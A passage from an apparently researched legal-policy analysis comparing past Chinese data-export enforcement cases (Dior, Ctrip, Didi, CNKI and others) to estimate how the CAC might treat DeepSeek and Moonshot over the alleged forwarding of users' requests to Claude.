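The closest legal match to the alleged forwarding is the case of the French fashion house Dior. On 12 May 2025, Dior sent its customers in China a text message about a data leak. Wang (2025) reports for China Daily that police and cybersecurity departments opened an investigation after the news coverage that followed. They found that Dior's Shanghai company had sent customers' information to headquarters in France without using any of the three export procedures. It had also not fully told customers how the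 recipient would handle their information, obtained their separate consent, or encrypted or de-identified the information it collected. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot probably committed the same breaches of notice and consent, and perhaps also failed to use an export procedure.

The police announced the penalty against Dior on 9 September 2025 but did not disclose what it was. Geopolitechs' *China's regulator issues first-ever penalty against a European company*, which translates the announcement, guesses that it was only a warning, since the police mentioned no fine. China Briefing's *Ctrip PIPL Fine* presents the warning as a fact. Dior was also in an easier position than Moonshot because the recipient of its data was its own parent company, which could have signed a standard contract at any time.

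A few days before the Dior announcement, a district office of the CAC in Guiyang, in south-west China, warned a local company over irregular data exports. According to Geopolitechs, the company had left cloud synchronisation on and kept its network logs for less than the required six months. It turned synchronisation off, and officials found no serious consequences.

The Shanghai office of the CAC published eight model cases on 16 January 2026. Regulators use such cases to show companies how they apply the law. Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026) summarises them. None involves AI, and six concern weak security or excessive collection of data inside China. In one of the two export cases, a hotel company applied for a security assessment of its booking system. The CAC decided that the company did not need to send certain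 kinds of personal information abroad, but the company kept sending them, and the regulator fined it. In the other case, a property manager exported guests' accommodation details and financial account information without following any export procedure, and received a warning.

The company that exported data after being refused permission fared worse than the property manager, which never asked. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, infers that regulators may take a more serious view when a company knowingly exports data after they have expressly refused permission. By that standard, DeepSeek and Moonshot would be closer to the property manager, since they presumably never asked the CAC about Claude. But nothing in the summary suggests that the property manager deceived its guests about where their data went.

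Ctrip's fine is harder to interpret because lawyers disagree about what the company did. On 13 June 2026 the Shanghai CAC announced a fine of 10 million yuan for Ctrip, the mainland business of Trip.com Group, China's largest online travel company. China Briefing calls it the highest fine so far for breaking the export rules. Luo writes that Ctrip obtained the CAC's approval but did not fully comply with it, while DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) says the company did not carry out the required assessments at all. China Briefing points out that the regulator did not specify which. If Luo is right, Ctrip disobeyed a decision addressed to it, as the hotel company did, and its fine is a weaker guide to what would happen to companies that never received such a decision.

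The PIPL reserves fines above 1 million yuan for serious cases. Ctrip's fine was larger than that, so on either account the regulator must have classed its exports as serious, unless it was punishing several separate acts. Nobody has suggested that the exports included police or military data. According to ChinaTravelNews' *Trip.com Group fined $1.4 million for illegal cross-border data transfers* (2026), Ctrip cooperated and made all the corrections required. A large consumer business can therefore pay millions of yuan for an illegal export with no known link to national security.

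The data fine was still small for Ctrip's owner, Trip.com. Six weeks later, the market regulator imposed a penalty of nearly 5.2 billion yuan on the company for monopolistic conduct, according to Fortune's *Trip.com struck with $765 million penalty from China over monopoly allegations* (2026). That penalty was about 520 times the data fine.

Luo also describes a case from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, where the provincial CAC fined a technology company 50,000 yuan (about $7,360) in April 2026 after hackers exploited a weak password and stole data overseas. Writing software to pick out requests and send them abroad, as DeepSeek allegedly did, is much harder to excuse than carelessness with a database.

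### Didi and CNKI

The two cases with the heaviest penalties began as cybersecurity reviews, a different procedure that the authorities introduced in 2020 to protect national security. None of the reports about DeepSeek and Moonshot mentions such a review.

The CAC announced its review of Didi on 2 July 2021, soon after the company listed in New York. Early in the investigation, the regulator ordered app stores to remove 25 of Didi's apps, according to Compliance Week. It announced its decision on 21 July 2022. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the announcement and an official's answers to journalists. The CAC found that Didi had unlawfully handled 64.7 billion pieces of personal information over seven years, including 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data, 167 million precise locations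 and almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums. Didi had also stored 57.8 million drivers' ID numbers in plain text and analysed where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them.

Didi's fine of 8.026 billion yuan was more than 4% of its annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC justified the fine partly by saying that Didi had refused clear instructions, pretended to comply and evaded supervision. It also said that Didi had handled data in ways that seriously affected national security, but kept those findings secret.

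DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022) collects comments from three analysts. Mingli Shi observed that a case presented as a cybersecurity matter had ended in a decision mainly about privacy. The PIPL allowed fines of up to 5% of turnover, far more than the other two laws did. Shi expected regulators to find such a decision easier next time, and to use the PIPL in security cases whenever they also found mishandled personal data. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School criticised the CAC for not publishing a detailed decision or explaining how it had calculated the fine, and thought there might be further, undisclosed punishments. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, attributed the harsh language to Didi's New York listing, which the company had pushed through without Beijing's approval, although the CAC's announcement did not mention the listing.

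CNKI's case followed a similar course. The CAC announced a cybersecurity review on 24 June 2022 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity investigation into CNKI*), explaining that the database held a great deal of personal information, as well as sensitive data on national defence, telecommunications and transport. CNKI also had more than 1,600 institutional customers overseas, according to Global Times' *China’s cybersecurity watchdog fines academic database 50m yuan* (2023). While the review was still open, CNKI told some of these customers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* that it would cut off part of their access from 1 April 2023 to comply with the export rules.

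In its decision of 1 September 2023, the CAC found that 14 CNKI apps collected personal information they did not need or users had not agreed to give, failed to publish clear rules, or made it hard to close an account. It fined CNKI 50 million yuan and ordered it to stop these practices. Sixth Tone's *China’s Controversial Academic Database Fined $6.8 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2023) quotes the lawyer Chen Jihong, who called the fine the maximum under the PIPL and said the findings of the security review could stay secret.

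Chen's remark is true only of the fixed maximum. In a separate antitrust case, CNKI paid 87.6 million yuan, or 5% of its 2021 domestic sales. If its 2022 turnover was similar, the PIPL's percentage limit would also have allowed a fine of about 88 million yuan. The CAC therefore appears to have imposed the fixed maximum although it could have imposed a larger fine. It might do the same with Moonshot, whose two limits are also fairly close.

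In both cases the government's concern was national security, but the published offences were breaches of ordinary privacy rules. The CAC could likewise punish Moonshot for exporting personal information without consent and not mention the cameras in Chengdu.

### The 2026 campaign on AI applications

The CAC was already policing AI companies when Anthropic published its report. In April 2026, the agency opened a four-month national campaign against abuses in AI applications. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* reproduces the plan in English. The first stage targeted problems with companies and their models, including unfiled models, weak content filters, unlawfully sourced training data, missing labels on AI-generated content, and AI agents that steal users' data or account keys. The later stage dealt mainly with harmful content, such as false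 news and fake videos of public figures.

The list did not include data exports. The closest item was "counterfeit and shell AI websites and applications". In Chinese technology slang, a shell is a product that puts a new name on somebody else's model. A chatbot that secretly passed questions to Claude would fit that description, though the CAC probably meant small copycat apps rather than the country's leading developers.

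The CAC announced the first results on 6 July. The authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and some 26,000 accounts, deleted over 6 million pieces of illegal content, and taken down more than 1,300 AI products on sale and nine open-source datasets. These figures come from a summary of the official notice in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree. The firm used AI to produce parts of the bulletin, but MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) gives the same totals.

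In the notice, the CAC cited DeepSeek as an example of good practice for building anomaly detection into its data collection and preparation. It also praised Alibaba for blocking prohibited content, Zhipu for a model that reviews text and images, and MiniMax for stopping people from using AI to write viruses. The summary does not mention Moonshot. Two months later, Anthropic accused all four of the praised companies of covertly distilling Claude.

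The notice is little guide to how the CAC would treat forwarding, because it concerns other conduct and records no order against DeepSeek. But it makes the present investigation more awkward for the CAC, because the 14 days of DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic counted fell in the same month that the regulator presented the company as a model for others. Officials who feel misled may want a severe penalty, but they would also have to explain why they noticed nothing during their own campaign.

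### How the alleged forwarding compares

The allegations involve much less data than Didi's case. Didi's 64.7 billion pieces of information are roughly 200,000 times Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests. The units differ, since one request can contain a whole spreadsheet, but no plausible adjustment would make the volumes similar. Ctrip is a better comparison. The regulator did not publish the volume in that case, but Ctrip had presumably passed the threshold for a security assessment, and Moonshot may also have passed it over several months.

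DeepSeek's app had 130 million monthly users in May 2026, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). Most of these users were probably unaffected, because Anthropic's allegation concerns developers who used coding tools.

The data in the DeepSeek and Moonshot investigation was at least as sensitive as any in the export cases. Dior lost control of names, addresses and shopping preferences, and the property manager exported financial details. Anthropic describes video that tracked one person across a city, working passwords for large companies, and software that looks up people's movements by ID number. Didi also held data on faces, locations and ID numbers, in enormous quantities. The evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot so far consists of only a few examples, and the CAC would need the companies' logs to determine whether those examples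 are typical.

The alleged concealment is harder to compare with earlier cases. Chinese regulators have been toughest on companies that defied them, such as Didi, which pretended to obey, and the Shanghai hotel company, which ignored a refusal. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly hid the forwarding from their users and from Anthropic, but neither is known to have disobeyed a direct order from the CAC. The Ministry of State Security's warning in June was general advice. Still, Moonshot told the public that Kimi used only its own model, and it promised not to send personal information abroad without separate consent. If it gave the CAC the same account in its filings, it may have deceived the regulator as well. Either company could also worsen its position by lying to inspectors now.

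The allegations go furthest beyond the earlier cases in their national-security content. The Dior and Ctrip cases have no known security element. CNKI held sensitive research, but the CAC never published a finding that the research had reached a foreign government. In Didi's case, disclosure to American regulators was only a feared possibility, whereas here an American company has already described the material in public. The material could also spread further, because on 8 September American security agencies urged AI developers to share what they knew about distillation campaigns with one another, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. These exchanges need not include users' files, but Beijing cannot check whether they do.

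### Why Alibaba is reportedly not the focus

Alibaba had more than four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot and DeepSeek combined. Jing Yang said the CAC chose those two companies because of the examples in Anthropic's report. There is also a simpler legal explanation, which is that Anthropic does not accuse Alibaba of forwarding users' questions to Claude. China's export rules do not forbid a company to learn from a foreign model, and if Alibaba wrote its own questions and saved Claude's answers, it may have exported almost no personal information, however many questions it asked.

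The timing supports this explanation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of generating over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The reported investigation began only after the September report, which added the claim that users' data had gone to Claude.

Politics may also have played a part, though this is an inference. An investigation of Alibaba would have been hard to present as anything but an inquiry into distillation, which the government denies is a problem. With DeepSeek and Moonshot, the CAC can limit its investigation to Chinese users' data. Alibaba's size might also protect it, since its Qwen app has even more users than DeepSeek's, although size has not deterred other regulators. Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026) lists Alibaba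 among the market regulator's major technology cases of 2021, and Trip.com was the next big company targeted.

No one has reported that the CAC cleared Alibaba. Alibaba could be a useful witness, because it or its suppliers may hold records of the DeepSeek requests that passed through the pool of accounts Anthropic traced to Alibaba.

### The case for a heavy penalty

The case for a severe outcome rests on what data was sent and who received it. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 reports official concern about military, police and company data, and similar concerns made the Didi and CNKI cases national-security matters. If Anthropic is right, the companies also forwarded the data deliberately, and at least one of them was promising its users the opposite. The CAC would find it hard to justify only a warning for such conduct after Ctrip paid 10 million yuan.

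Shi's prediction after the Didi decision fits these facts well. The CAC's real concern may be state data, but requests full of names and ID numbers would let it use the PIPL, which has higher fines. DLA Piper concludes from the recent cases that regulators are no longer merely educating companies about exports. In 2022 the CAC promised to publicise typical cases as warnings to others, and few cases would get more attention from Chinese AI developers than this one.

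The government may also feel let down by Moonshot. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry denied that the company had distilled American models, and this denial would become an embarrassment if the CAC found that Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts to develop Kimi. Lu's account of Didi suggests that Beijing severely punishes companies that let it down. However, Didi had gone against the regulators' wishes before it listed, and no comparable defiance is known in this case.

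App removal is the measure to fear most, and the CAC removed Didi's apps before it had decided anything. An AI company might suffer even more from this than Didi did, because its customers can switch to a rival's chatbot in minutes.

### The case for a light or quiet outcome

DeepSeek and Moonshot matter to China's industrial policy in a way that CNKI and Ctrip did not. On 30 July 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo called for faster adoption and better governance of AI across the economy, according to Merits & Tree. Earlier that month Xinhua, the state news agency, had celebrated Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technology and economy. They wrote more than a year before the investigation.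 If they are right, the CAC would probably hesitate to cripple two of the country's best developers while the government believes it is in a race with the United States.

A public finding would also help Washington. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September, they said the Chinese government might know about it and that it could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Caixin Global quotes the allegation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In reply, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and called for the two countries to work together.

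If the CAC announced that Moonshot had sent its users' questions to Claude, it would confirm that the company had access to a model it was not allowed to use. American officials would surely present this as proof that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers, although it would not prove this. A Chinese decision that punished the export of the Chengdu footage as a threat to national security would also work against Beijing, because it would confirm that the footage is genuine and important. At present nobody outside Anthropic can be certain of either.

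The smaller cases also suggest a lenient outcome. The property manager exported financial data without following any procedure and paid no fine. If the CAC treated the forwarding as an ordinary breach, DeepSeek and Moonshot could also avoid a PIPL fine by stopping it. They could have stopped within hours of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic has good reason to close the accounts they used. The CAC may conclude that the harm has already happened and that it can get what it wants, such as a promise to keep all requests in China, without a formal case.

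These arguments count more against publicizing a penalty than against imposing one, and the CAC can punish a company while disclosing little. It told the public almost nothing about what Ctrip had exported or to whom, and the police did not disclose Dior's penalty. The CAC could fine Moonshot for unlawfully exporting personal information without mentioning Claude, Anthropic or distillation, and deal with the police and military material in secret. On the evidence so far, such a narrow decision, or private orders with no announcement, seems more likely than a public penalty like Didi's. This inference rests on seven cases that differ in important ways, and it would change if investigators found that the forwarding was much larger than Anthropic saw or that either company had lied to them.

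The lack of news by early December 2026 does not favour either reading. Counting from Anthropic's report on 10 September, an investigation as short as Dior's would end in early January 2027, and one as long as Didi's or CNKI's would end in the autumn of 2027. The 90-day limit on formal cases may not shorten the investigation much, because the CAC can investigate before it opens a case. Horsley noted that the CAC opened its case against Didi only after the cybersecurity review had ended.
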